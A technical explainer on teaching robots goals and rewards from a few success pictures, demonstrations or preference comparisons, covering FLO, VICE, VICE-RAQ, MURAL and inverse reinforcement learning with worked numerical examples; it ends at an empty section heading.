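# Teaching robots goals and skills from a few demonstrations or preferences

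## What it means to teach a robot from a few examples

In robot learning, a machine acquires behaviour from data, whereas a conventional industrial robot follows a program that an engineer wrote for one job. Many robot learning methods need a lot of data for every new task, either recorded performances or long trial and error against a scoring rule. Few-shot teaching tries to convey a new task with very little data, such as five photographs of the finished job, one recorded performance, or a limited number of judgements about which of two attempts was better. When it works, it does so because the system has already learned from other tasks (the prior tasks) what goals, rewards or movements tend to look like. The person who supplies the examples or judgements is the teacher. Many experiments replace that person with a simulated teacher, a program that answers by consulting the true score.

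### One task, four ways to convey it

*Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) illustrates its method with a robot arm that has to place a fork to the right of a plate on a table. A person could convey this task to the robot in at least four ways, each carrying different information.

Traditionally, a programmer writes the reward by hand, as a rule that gives 1 when the fork lies a few centimetres to the right of the plate and 0 otherwise. The rule needs the positions of the fork and plate as numbers, but a camera provides only pixels. Engineers often get round this with extra sensors; Xie and colleagues list a scale or thermal camera for pouring, motion capture for tracking a pancake and an accelerometer on a door handle. Even with perfect measurements, a rule of 1 or 0 gives the robot nothing to learn from until it succeeds by accident.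 *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) describes the alternative, a graded reward, for a door-opening robot. That reward has to combine the door's angle and the hand's distance from the handle into one number. Graded rewards are hard to get right. For example, if the programmer rewards reducing the distance between the fork and the spot beside the plate, the robot can increase its reward by shoving the plate towards the fork. Getting a high reward without the behaviour the teacher wanted is called reward exploitation.

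A demonstration is a recording of a task being performed, normally with both camera images and motor commands. If someone steers a robot arm to place a fork on a table, the recording shows how to grasp and carry the fork and where it ended up. It also includes many details that may not matter, such as the arm's height along the way and the fork's exact position on the table.

A picture of success shows only the end result. The teacher can easily make one by laying a fork down by hand and photographing it, but the photograph doesn't show how to grasp the fork.

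In a comparison, the teacher watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. Although this gives only a single yes-or-no answer, it can rank two failures, such as a fork landing near the plate and a fork landing on the floor, which a collection of success pictures cannot do. Comparisons also suit behaviour that a person can recognise but could not perform. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about robots with many joints and very non-human bodies.

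### States, actions, policies and rewards

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, which here means the positions of the arm, fork and plate. Often the robot has only an observation, such as a camera image. An action $a$ is the command sent to the motors at one step. A trajectory $\tau$ is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt, and a segment is a short piece of it. The segments that Christiano and colleagues showed to people lasted one to two seconds. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into actions.

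A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state and action. The score of a whole attempt, its return, adds these numbers up:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and observes the rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, which is the expected discounted sum of rewards. A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the rule by which one state leads to the next, the reward and the discount factor. The textbook version assumes that the environment supplies the reward, but a robot working at a kitchen table gets no reward unless a person provides it in some form.

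### What to achieve and how to do it

Learning a goal and learning a movement are separate problems. Xie and colleagues learn only the goal. Their system produces a goal classifier, a network that takes an image and returns the probability that it shows the task completed. A planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm must then find the movements that raise this probability. A reward function learned from demonstrations or comparisons also requires this second step.

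After learning a reward function, the robot must still practise, in simulation or on the table, or plan with a model of what its actions will do. Hejna and Sadigh accept this extra work because fitting a reward function to a teacher's answers is ordinary supervised learning, like learning to label photographs, whereas adapting the policy directly would involve the difficult optimisation that reinforcement learning is known for. They expect learning the reward to require fewer answers than adapting the policy.

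Other methods learn how to act. In *Skill Preferences* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2021), a skill is a short sequence of actions that a network can produce from a compact code. The network's encoder compresses recorded movement into the code, and its decoder turns a code and the current state back into motor commands. Skills on their own contain no goal, so a robot that can reach, grip and turn knobs still needs something else to select among those skills. *In-Context Learning for Robots*, a survey by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a packing robot that can already grasp every part but needs a demonstration to show the order in which to pack them.

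A single demonstration can also both specify a task and show how to carry it out. In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) give a policy one demonstration as an input at run time, without changing the network's weights. The policy then acts without practicing first. Researchers call this input a demonstration prompt, by analogy with the examples people include in a language model's prompt.

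### Two models of the teacher

To infer a reward function from a signal, an algorithm needs an assumption about how the teacher's behaviour depends on the reward the teacher has in mind. Two such assumptions recur throughout this literature.

The Boltzmann model covers demonstrations. It treats the teacher as someone who could have shown any trajectory and who tends, imperfectly, towards the better ones. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

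$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta R(\tau)\big)}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp\big(\beta R(\tau')\big)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all trajectories the teacher could have shown. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the teacher picks the better option. Suppose there are three ways to lay the fork: neatly, worth 3; crookedly, worth 2; and on the floor, worth 0. With $\beta = 1$, the model gives the neat placement a probability of about 71%, the crooked one 26% and the floor 4%. With $\beta = 5$, the neat placement rises above 99%. With $\beta = 0$, the teacher chooses at random. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) fix $\beta$ at 1 in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm searches for the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because it infers the reward from behaviour.

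The Bradley-Terry model covers comparisons. It says that the probability of preferring segment 1 to segment 2 is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t)\big) + \exp\big(\sum_t r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\big)}$$

If the rewards in the first segment sum to 2 and those in the second to 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 73%. Sums of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of each player's chance of winning.

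The reward network is then trained to reduce a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's actual answer, so less expected answers produce larger losses. If the network predicts a 73% chance that the teacher will choose the first segment and the teacher does, the loss is about 0.31. If the teacher chooses the second segment, the loss is 1.31, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the reward for the second segment and lower it for the first. To allow for mistakes by the teacher, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. This lowers the 73% prediction to about 71% and caps the predicted probability of either answer at 95%.

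The Boltzmann model becomes the Bradley-Terry model when the teacher has exactly two options, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) builds a general theory on this, treating every signal as a choice from a set of options. In this theory, comparisons and demonstrations differ in the size of the set and whether the teacher has seen it. Someone comparing two clips sees both, while someone giving a demonstration implicitly chooses among all possible trajectories. This makes the demonstration more informative but riskier to interpret, because the algorithm has to assume what the options were. The algorithm also needs a value for $\beta$, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that setting it too high is particularly harmful. Researchers disagree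 about whether people choose this way at all.

### Why a few signals fit many goals

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a small example. A robot crosses a grid with a rug in it, and its reward has unknown weights for going on the rug, getting the rug dirty and reaching the goal square. The teacher compares two paths and prefers the one around the rug to the one over it. If the teacher makes no mistakes, this preference rules out every reward function in which walking on the rug is good, which is half of the possibilities. It gives no information about the weight on the goal square, because both paths end there. A demonstration rules out more, because the teacher could have stopped short of the goal but didn't.

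A reward model can have far more than three weights. The reward network of Hejna and Sadigh has three layers of 256 units, and so more than 130,000 weights, while a hundred yes-or-no answers carry at most a hundred bits of information. Many different settings of those weights would fit all hundred answers but disagree on other cases. Photographs can be ambiguous in the same way. Five photographs of a fork to the right of a plate may also all show the fork on the right half of the table, the fork pointing away from the camera, and the robot's arm out of the way, so they don't establish which of these features is the goal. *ICLR* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from demonstration prompts, notes a similar ambiguity in demonstrations, where the same actions in a cluttered scene may fit several different objectives.

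More signals of the right kind would resolve much of this ambiguity. For instance, a photograph with the plate on the far right of the table would distinguish "right of the plate" from "right half of the table". But Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit demonstrations or comparisons equally well even with infinite data. This is often harmless, as when two reward functions differ only in scale and lead to the same best behaviour. It can also be harmful, because *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that, when preferences depend on summed rewards, two reward functions can produce identical preferences yet make different actions best.

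The fork can illustrate how. Suppose an attempt lasts at most 30 steps and ends as soon as the fork is in place, with a reward of −1 for each step before that, 10 for the placement, and no discounting. The best policy is to place the fork as quickly as possible. Adding 2 to every reward raises the totals of all clips of the same length by the same amount, so the teacher's comparisons between them don't change. But each step before the placement now earns 1, so the best policy is to wait until step 30 to place the fork, for a total of 41.

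Something other than the new signals must therefore choose among the goals that fit. In the notation of probability, the belief in a reward function after a signal is proportional to two factors:

$$P(r \mid \text{signal}) \propto P(\text{signal} \mid r)\; P(r)$$

The teacher model gives $P(\text{signal} \mid r)$. The other factor, $P(r)$, is the prior, which is how plausible the reward function was before any signals were seen. With few signals, the inferred reward function depends mostly on the prior. If two reward functions fit every possible signal equally well, the choice between them depends entirely on the prior, and if the prior favours the wrong one, more signals of the same kind will not correct the error.

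For a long time researchers supplied the prior by hand. They restricted the reward to a weighted sum of a few features they had picked for the problem, which Xu and colleagues note is a strong assumption about what matters in the task. Few-shot methods instead learn the prior from earlier tasks. In Xie and colleagues' training images, the arm's pose is random and does not affect whether an image counts as a success. Success depends, in task after task, on where one object lies relative to another. A classifier trained on these tasks and then given five pictures of a fork and a plate will tend to classify new images by the objects' relative position. This can help only if the tasks have something in common. Xie and colleagues would expect little useful knowledge to carry over if every task had a completely distinct visual concept.

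### Meta-learning

Meta-learning is training a model on many tasks so that a little data suffices to adapt it to a new one. The algorithm behind several of the robot methods is MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. It leaves the architecture of the network alone and searches for good starting weights $\theta$:

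$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{test}}\Big(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the inner step. The algorithm takes a few examples from prior task $i$, measures the network's error on them, $\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{train}}$, and moves the weights a short distance, set by $\alpha$, in the direction that reduces the error. Learning from $K$ examples is called $K$-shot learning. The outer loop then tests the adapted weights on other examples of the same task, adds up these test errors over many tasks, and changes the starting weights to reduce the total. Finn and colleagues describe this as treating entire tasks as training examples. Computing the change to the starting weights requires additional computation because the algorithm must differentiate through the inner step, taking a gradient of a gradient.

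MAML should do better than ordinary training on all the tasks together because it can handle tasks whose labels conflict. Suppose the prior tasks include "fork left of the plate" and "fork right of the plate". A single classifier trained on both receives contradictory labels for the same photograph, so its accuracy can't rise much above 50%. MAML instead optimizes the starting weights so that one inner training step on a few pictures from either task produces a classifier for that task, regardless of how the weights perform before that step. A new task then requires only the inner step.

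The method works with any error that has a gradient, so it needs little change to learn from different signals. Xie and colleagues use the error of an image classifier, Xu and colleagues use the improbability of demonstrations under the Boltzmann model, and Hejna and Sadigh use the Bradley-Terry loss. Xu and colleagues argue that the starting weights then act as $P(r)$, since a step or two of adaptation can only reach reward functions close to the starting one. This is a weakness when the new task is very different from the earlier tasks, and Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to do better in that case.

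### What "few-shot" counts

"Few-shot" refers only to the human signals for the new task. The data from prior tasks can be very large. To arrange objects on a table, Xie and colleagues use five pictures of the new goal, after first using 5,490 labelled images from 122 prior tasks. Hejna and Sadigh use ten prior tasks, with 25 variations of each and 6,000 comparisons per variation. A program labelled these 1.5 million comparisons from the known rewards. The drawing policy of Patel and colleagues copies a new figure from one demonstration after training on 2,000 other figures with five demonstrations each.

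"Few" does not mean a fixed number. It can mean a single demonstration. Hejna and Sadigh collected between 36 and 100 comparisons per task from real people, but up to 2,500 from a simulated teacher on their hardest manipulation task. Wang and colleagues, also using a simulated teacher, needed 300 to 1,000 for most of their tasks. These figures are small only compared with the thousands or tens of thousands that comparable methods need when they don't draw on prior tasks.

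A count of demonstrations can't be converted into an equivalent count of preference comparisons, because the two require different work. Contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study averaged three to five seconds per comparison, so 2,500 comparisons would take roughly two to three and a half hours. For each demonstration, someone has to perform the task with the robot's arm or a similar gripper.

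Six cases cover most of the range. They differ in what the teacher supplies, what the system infers from it, and where the prior knowledge comes from.

| Case | Signal for the new task | What the system infers | Source of prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal classifier (Xie and colleagues) | Five pictures of success | The probability that an image shows the task completed | Success and failure images from prior tasks |
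| Reward from demonstrations (Xu and colleagues) | One or a few demonstrations | A reward function | Demonstrations of prior tasks |
| Reward from comparisons (Hejna and Sadigh) | 36 to 2,500 comparisons | A reward function | Comparisons from prior tasks |
| Skills (Wang and colleagues) | 300 to 1,000 comparisons for most tasks | A reward function over skills | A mix of expert and random movement, with 120 labels to tell them apart |
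| Demonstration prompt (Patel and colleagues) | One demonstration | Actions, with the weights unchanged | Demonstrations of up to 2,000 prior tasks |
| Reward model trained once | Few or no new labels | A reward for the task at hand | One model's training on data from many tasks |

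## Learning a goal from five pictures of success

Before 2018, researchers trained a robot's success classifier by collecting a large set of labelled images for one task, usually with failures as well as successes, and training a network to tell them apart. They started again for each new task. In 2018 Xie and colleagues introduced learning a goal from a few pictures with a method called few-shot learning of objectives (FLO), which reused data from other tasks.

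The teacher supplies only successes. Collecting failures takes time, and Xie and colleagues expect the average user to find the request counter-intuitive.

### Learning without failures

Success pictures alone make a poor training set. A network that answers "success" to every image fits five positive examples perfectly, and ordinary training pushes it towards that answer. FLO gets round this with a variant of MAML called concept acquisition through meta-learning (CAML), which Grant and colleagues had introduced the year before. The inner step uses positive examples only:

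$$\theta_j' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \sum_{o \,\in\, \mathcal{D}_j^+} -\log f(o;\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_j^+$ is the set of success pictures for task $j$, and $f(o;\theta)$ is the probability of success that the network gives to image $o$. The outer loop works as in MAML, but its test images include failures as well as successes:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \sum_{(o,y)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}_i^{\text{test}}} -\Big[\,y \log f(o;\theta_i') + (1-y)\log\big(1-f(o;\theta_i')\big)\Big]$$

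The label $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the inner step makes the network classify everything as a success, the second term becomes very large on the failures, and the outer loop moves the starting weights away from that outcome. The failures all come from the prior tasks, where the researchers labelled them once, so the teacher of a new task never has to provide any.

### A classifier small enough to work by hand

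Suppose two numbers describe each picture. The fork offset is 1 when the fork is to the right of the plate and −1 when it is to the left. The arm position is 1 when the robot's arm is on the right of the picture and −1 when it is on the left. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get $z$, and outputs $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both weights start at zero, so every picture initially scores 0.5.

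The teacher wants the fork on the right and gives one picture of success, (1, 1), in which the arm is also on the right. The gradient of the loss is −0.5 for each weight, so a step of size 2 moves the weights to (1, 1). A correct picture with the arm on the other side, (1, −1), now has a sum of 1 − 1 = 0 and scores 0.5. A wrong picture with the arm on the right, (−1, 1), also scores 0.5. The classifier can't separate them because the single example raised the weight on the arm as much as the weight on the fork.

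In a real network, earlier layers compute the features, and the outer loop can change those layers. We can imitate this by multiplying the arm position by a scale $c$ before it reaches the classifier. After the same inner step, the weights are $(1, c)$, and the two pictures score $\sigma(1-c^2)$ and $\sigma(c^2-1)$. With $c = 1$ both scores are 0.5, as before. With $c = 0.5$ they are 0.68 and 0.32, and with $c = 0$ they are 0.73 and 0.27. As $c$ goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0, the outer loss on these two pictures falls from 1.39 to 0.77 to 0.63. A larger $c$ gives a lower loss on prior pictures where the arm happens to be where it was in the example, but the average loss over random arm positions is lowest at $c = 0$, so prior tasks can teach a model to ignore the arm.

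The same toy example shows what the failures contribute. If the classifier also has a constant term $c$ that starts at 0, the inner step raises it to 1, because every example in that step is positive and pushes the score up. The correct picture then scores 0.88 and the wrong one 0.5, and the outer loss penalises that 0.5. If $c$ instead starts at about −1.7, the inner step brings it to roughly zero and the scores become 0.84 and 0.16. The outer loop can find such a starting value only because its loss includes pictures that the adapted classifier should reject.

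For real photographs, Xie and colleagues used a network with three convolutional layers, the first initialized with weights from a standard image-recognition network. A spatial soft-argmax then reduces each feature from the last of these layers to its coordinates in the image. The remaining layers therefore work with positions, which suits goals about where one object lies relative to another.

### From a probability to a reward

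The simplest reward is the classifier's probability itself. Xie and colleagues found that this works reasonably well, but that the probabilities are not always reliable. They therefore apply a threshold $h$ to the adapted classifier $g$:

$$r(o) = \begin{cases} g(o) & \text{if } g(o) \ge h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They choose $h$ by testing which value works best on separate validation tasks. In the toy example with $h = 0.6$, the correct picture gets a reward of 0.73 and the wrong one gets zero. Without a threshold, the robot would receive 0.27 at every step for leaving the fork on the wrong side. The drawback is a sparser reward signal, since a near miss below the threshold gets the same zero as a fork on the floor.

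For a task in stages, such as setting a table, the teacher gives a few success pictures for each stage and the system infers one classifier per stage. The robot pursues the first goal until its classifier detects success, then switches to the next. Xie and colleagues used this to move three objects into a chosen arrangement. If a classifier detects success wrongly, the robot leaves that stage too early. While the robot works on the second stage, its reward also doesn't depend on keeping the result of the first.

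### Arranging objects with a real arm

The main experiment used a Sawyer, a research arm with seven joints, and a camera pointed at a table. To build the prior data, the researchers placed pairs of objects in many relative positions and photographed each one. Each task was a particular relation between two objects, such as the first being to the left of the second. There were 122 tasks, with about 25 positive and 45 negative images each, and some photographs were used in more than one task. The researchers included more negatives than positives because there are more ways to get an arrangement wrong than right. They also varied the arm's position between photographs and added unrelated objects, or distractors, to about a third of the images.

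The robot planned its actions with a video prediction model instead of learning a policy for each arrangement. The model was trained on the robot's own recorded movements, without human labels. A planner sampled sequences of actions, the model predicted the resulting images, and the goal classifier scored them. The planner repeated this search as the robot moved.

The test covered 20 tasks with 10 pairs of objects. All the objects, including the distractors, were new to the classifier. Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018) describe the same experiment in *Visual Foresight* and add that the goals lay in the eight compass directions. A trial counted as a success if more than half of one object ended up correctly positioned relative to the other.

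Xie and colleagues compared FLO with two measures of distance to the nearest of the five success pictures. One was the difference between pixels. The other was the distance between codes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a short code. They report that FLO produced substantially more successful behaviour on average. In the examples they show, planning with either distance mostly moved the arm to where it had been in a success picture and left the objects out of place. The toy classifier made the same error before it learned to ignore the arm.

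The researchers attributed each of FLO's failures to either the classifier or the planner. They counted a failure as the classifier's if it accepted a final image that didn't show success or rejected a correct plan. They attributed the rest to the planner, for instance when a plan looked successful in the predicted video but didn't work on the table. About half of the failures on single tasks came from the planner and its prediction model. From this they estimate that the planner could have achieved at least 85% of the tasks with a suitable measure of success.

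The most common failure involved distractor objects unlike any in the prior data. Xie and colleagues suggest collecting images with a wider range of distractors, or generating them by data augmentation. This seems right to me, but whoever prepares the prior data still has to guess which objects will turn up. Some later success detectors start from a large vision-language model trained on a far wider range of images, and specify the task with a written question instead of five pictures.

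### Shaping a rope and finding an object

The other two experiments ran in simulation and used trial and error instead of the video planner. In one, a gripper had to push a rope of pearls into a given shape. A program made the tasks by moving the gripper at random and freezing the rope whenever a pearl had shifted by more than 10 cm. It then varied the rope's colour and position on the table, so that only the shape mattered. The prior data had 360 such tasks with 30 positive images each. The negatives were positive images from other tasks and a shared pool of 1,000 images from random movement.

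On 30 test shapes, the researchers lined up the centres of the final and target ropes and measured the average distance between matching pearls. FLO's median distance was 0.27, against 0.54 for pixel distance and 0.59 for the autoencoder. An oracle, which used the true pearl positions as its reward, reached 0.16. FLO closed about 70% of the gap between pixel distance and the oracle. The oracle trained on the same measure used to score the results, so no method working from images could be expected to beat it.

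In the navigation experiment, an agent had to find a particular object in VizDoom, a first-person 3D environment. The prior data covered 100 tasks with 50 positive and 50 negative images each, plus shared negatives. The researchers ran five trials on each of nine tasks, and a person judged whether the target had appeared in the lower third of the agent's view. FLO succeeded in 77.8% of the 45 trials, pixel distance in 33% and the autoencoder in 44%. VizDoom has few objects, so the test used new combinations of targets and distractors rather than new targets. This makes it an easier test of generalisation than the one on the real arm.

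### When the policy finds the classifier's mistakes

The rope experiment also exposed reward exploitation, a more serious weakness than difficulty with unfamiliar objects. In most of the tasks where FLO's policy did badly, reinforcement learning had raised the learned reward, but the policy had found rope shapes that the classifier wrongly accepted.

A classifier can be very accurate and still fail in this way. Suppose it wrongly accepts one failure in a thousand, and random movement produces a real success once in ten thousand states. The robot then meets about ten false successes for every real one. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to reward, so it will probably settle on a false success. Accuracy on a fixed set of test images is a poor measure of this risk, because training pushes the policy toward images outside that set. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement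 Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) notes that planners can also exploit inaccuracies in both the prediction model and the reward function.

FLO's threshold removes doubtful successes, but not failures that its classifier confidently labels as successes. The classifier also stays fixed after adapting to the five pictures, so a policy that finds such an error can keep exploiting it. Xie and colleagues proposed retraining the classifier on negative examples gathered during learning, and pointed to a method published the same year.

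### The robot's own attempts as negatives

That method, VICE, comes from *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018). The robot acts with its current policy, and the algorithm trains the classifier to separate the teacher's success examples from the states the robot has just visited, which serve as negative examples. It then updates the policy using the new classifier and repeats. If the policy finds a state that the classifier wrongly labels a success, that state soon fills the set of negative examples and its reward drops.

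Labeling everything the robot does as failure mislabels its successes once the policy is good, but the success examples keep this from ruining the classifier. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, an ideal classifier outputs a state's share of the success examples divided by the sum of that share and its share of the robot's recent states. An arrangement that makes up 20% of the success examples and 5% of the robot's recent states therefore scores 0.2/0.25, or 0.8. When the policy improves and reaches that arrangement 20% of the time, the score falls only to 0.5. A false success that makes up 30% of the robot's states and none of the examples scores zero.

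VICE corrects for the remaining drop by building the policy into the classifier:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The term $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The robot trains on $f$, which at convergence gives the log probability of success.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier trained on the same success examples and on states visited by a random policy. They also trained a policy on the true success signal, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the average final distance to the goal over five trials, so lower is better.

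| Simulated task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged "ant" crawling to a spot 3 m away | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing a cylinder, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant ended almost as far from the goal as it had started. VICE even beat the true signal on two tasks, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the learned reward rising gradually as the robot approaches the goal. The pushing result supports this well, but on the ant task, the runs with the true signal varied too much for five trials to establish the advantage.

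These figures come from a version that rewards the robot for being in a successful state at every step. Fu and colleagues also derived an objective that rewards succeeding at least once during an attempt, which is closer to what people mean by reaching a goal. In a separate test with hand-set probabilities, a simulated running robot got within 0.97 of its target on average under the "at least once" objective and within 2.01 under the "every step" one. Its average distance from the target over the whole attempt was about the same under both. A goal classifier evaluates single images, so someone still has to decide how to count success over time.

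### Asking about the likeliest successes

VICE needed hundreds or thousands of success examples and, in its original form, millions of steps of practice. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) adapted it for a real robot in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. Their version reuses stored experience instead of discarding it after each update. It also learns from photographs alone, whereas the original also required the action that accompanied each success. To smooth the reward, they trained the classifier on blended pairs of images, with the labels blended in the same proportions.

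Their main addition was the active query. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the teacher one image from its recent practice and asks whether it shows a success. The algorithm picks the image with the highest predicted probability of success. Singh and colleagues found that the more usual choice, the image the classifier is least certain about, did not work very well. The policy learns to reach states that score highly, so the harmful mistakes are failures with high scores, which these queries can catch. If the teacher says yes, the algorithm adds the image to the success examples. A no requires no change, because VICE already treats the robot's states as negatives.

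The researchers tested the combined method, VICE-RAQ, on a Sawyer arm in three tasks, with 80 pictures of success per task. They also tested each half alone. VICE makes no queries, and RAQ makes queries but doesn't use the robot's other states as negative examples. They measured each success rate over ten trials.

| Task | Practice | Queries | Fixed classifier | VICE | RAQ | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
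| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 90 minutes | 25 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book in an empty slot on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The fixed classifier failed every time, which is strong evidence that exploitation matters on real robots as well as in simulation. The comparison between the two halves is less certain, because with ten trials an observed 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and ten successes out of ten with a true rate as low as about 70%.

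The bookshelf task also had a goal that a single image can't express, because the book could go in more than one free slot. The success pictures showed books in different slots, and the trained robot usually chose the one nearest to where it started. A robot trying to match one photograph would have carried the book to the same slot every time.

FLO needs only five pictures because it draws on prior tasks, but it doesn't correct its classifier during practice. VICE-RAQ does, but it starts each task from scratch and needs 80 pictures and a teacher who is available for hours to answer questions. Singh and colleagues list this among their method's limitations and, citing FLO, suggest meta-learning across tasks to reduce the number of pictures and queries.

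### Rewarding states the classifier has not seen

Negatives from the robot's own practice can create another difficulty. A classifier that separates the success pictures from everything visited so far may give almost every visited state a score near zero, and the robot then has no indication of which way to go. *MURAL* (2021) addresses this with a classifier that takes account of its own uncertainty. For each state, the method considers two retrained classifiers, one with the state labelled a success and one with it labelled a failure, and compares how well each can fit its label:

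$$p(\text{success} \mid s) = \frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_0}$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability of success from the classifier trained on the success label, and $p_0$ is the probability of failure from the one trained on the failure label. In a region the robot has never visited, either label is easy to fit, so both probabilities are near 1 and the state scores about 0.5. Where the robot has failed many times, one more success label barely changes the classifier, so $p_1$ is near 0, $p_0$ is near 1, and the score is near 0. This gives the robot a reason to explore, whereas FLO's threshold would often give no reward for an uncertain state.

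Retraining a network twice for every state would take far too long. *MURAL* uses meta-learning to find starting weights from which a small update approximates the full retraining. The meta-training uses relabelled states from the current task, so it speeds up computation but brings in no knowledge from prior tasks. The paper reports better results than earlier classifier-based methods on navigation and manipulation problems.

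## Learning a reward function from a few demonstrations

In some tasks, the route matters as well as the outcome. For example, a robot may have to carry a mug of coffee across a desk without passing over a laptop. Pictures of a successful outcome don't show the route, but the teacher can demonstrate the task instead. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) then searches for a reward function that makes the demonstration likely.

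### Matching what the teacher did

The most common version, maximum-entropy IRL, uses the Boltzmann model, in which better trajectories are exponentially more probable. In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the mug is above the laptop. Let $\Phi(\tau)$ be the total of each feature over a trajectory and $\theta$ the weights. Given $N$ demonstrations, the algorithm maximises their average log probability:

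$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \theta^\top \Phi(\tau_i) \;-\; \log \sum_{\tau'} \exp\big(\theta^\top \Phi(\tau')\big)$$

Raising the reward of the demonstrations increases this objective, but raising the reward of everything else the teacher could have done decreases it. The gradient is a difference between two sets of feature counts:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi(\tau_i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_\theta}\big[\Phi(\tau)\big]$$

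The left-hand term is the feature counts in the demonstrations, and the right-hand term is the expected counts under the model's current weights. If a feature's count is lower in the demonstrations than its expected count, its weight goes down. Calculating the expected counts takes the most computation, because each time the weights change, the algorithm has to solve a reinforcement learning problem to work out how someone following the new reward would behave.

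### One demonstration, two rewards

Suppose the robot can carry the mug straight across the middle of the desk, where the laptop lies, or around the edge. One feature counts passes over the laptop and another counts passes over the middle of the desk, so the straight route has counts (1, 1) and the edge route has counts (0, 0). The teacher demonstrates the edge route once.

With both weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of 0.5, so the expected counts are (0.5, 0.5). The demonstration's counts are (0, 0), so the gradient is −0.5 for both weights. A step of size 2 changes the weights to (−1, −1) and raises the demonstrated route's probability to 0.88. But two other rewards fit the demonstration equally well, and the three give different route probabilities once someone moves the laptop to the edge of the desk.

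| Reward | Weight on laptop | Weight on middle | Probability of the demonstrated route | Probability of going straight across after the laptop moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | −2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Avoid the middle of the desk | 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Half of each | −1 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Running the algorithm for longer doesn't help. The two weights have the same gradient, so they decrease together. They also never converge, because the demonstration contains no passes over the laptop while the model always gives such passes some probability. In practice the algorithm has to stop early or penalise large weights.

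A second demonstration with the laptop at the edge would distinguish between the rewards. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) automate the choice of which demonstration to request next in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm first has the teacher demonstrate in each available version of the environment in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests demonstrations wherever they would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They report needing up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. *Masked IRL* (2025) also uses instructions. It pairs each demonstration with one, has a language model judge which parts of the state matter, and trains the reward to ignore the rest. In the desk example, "keep the coffee away from my laptop" would remove the middle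 of the desk from consideration.

Both of these ask the teacher for something more. Learning from prior tasks can instead supply the missing preference before the teacher starts.

### Learning the starting weights

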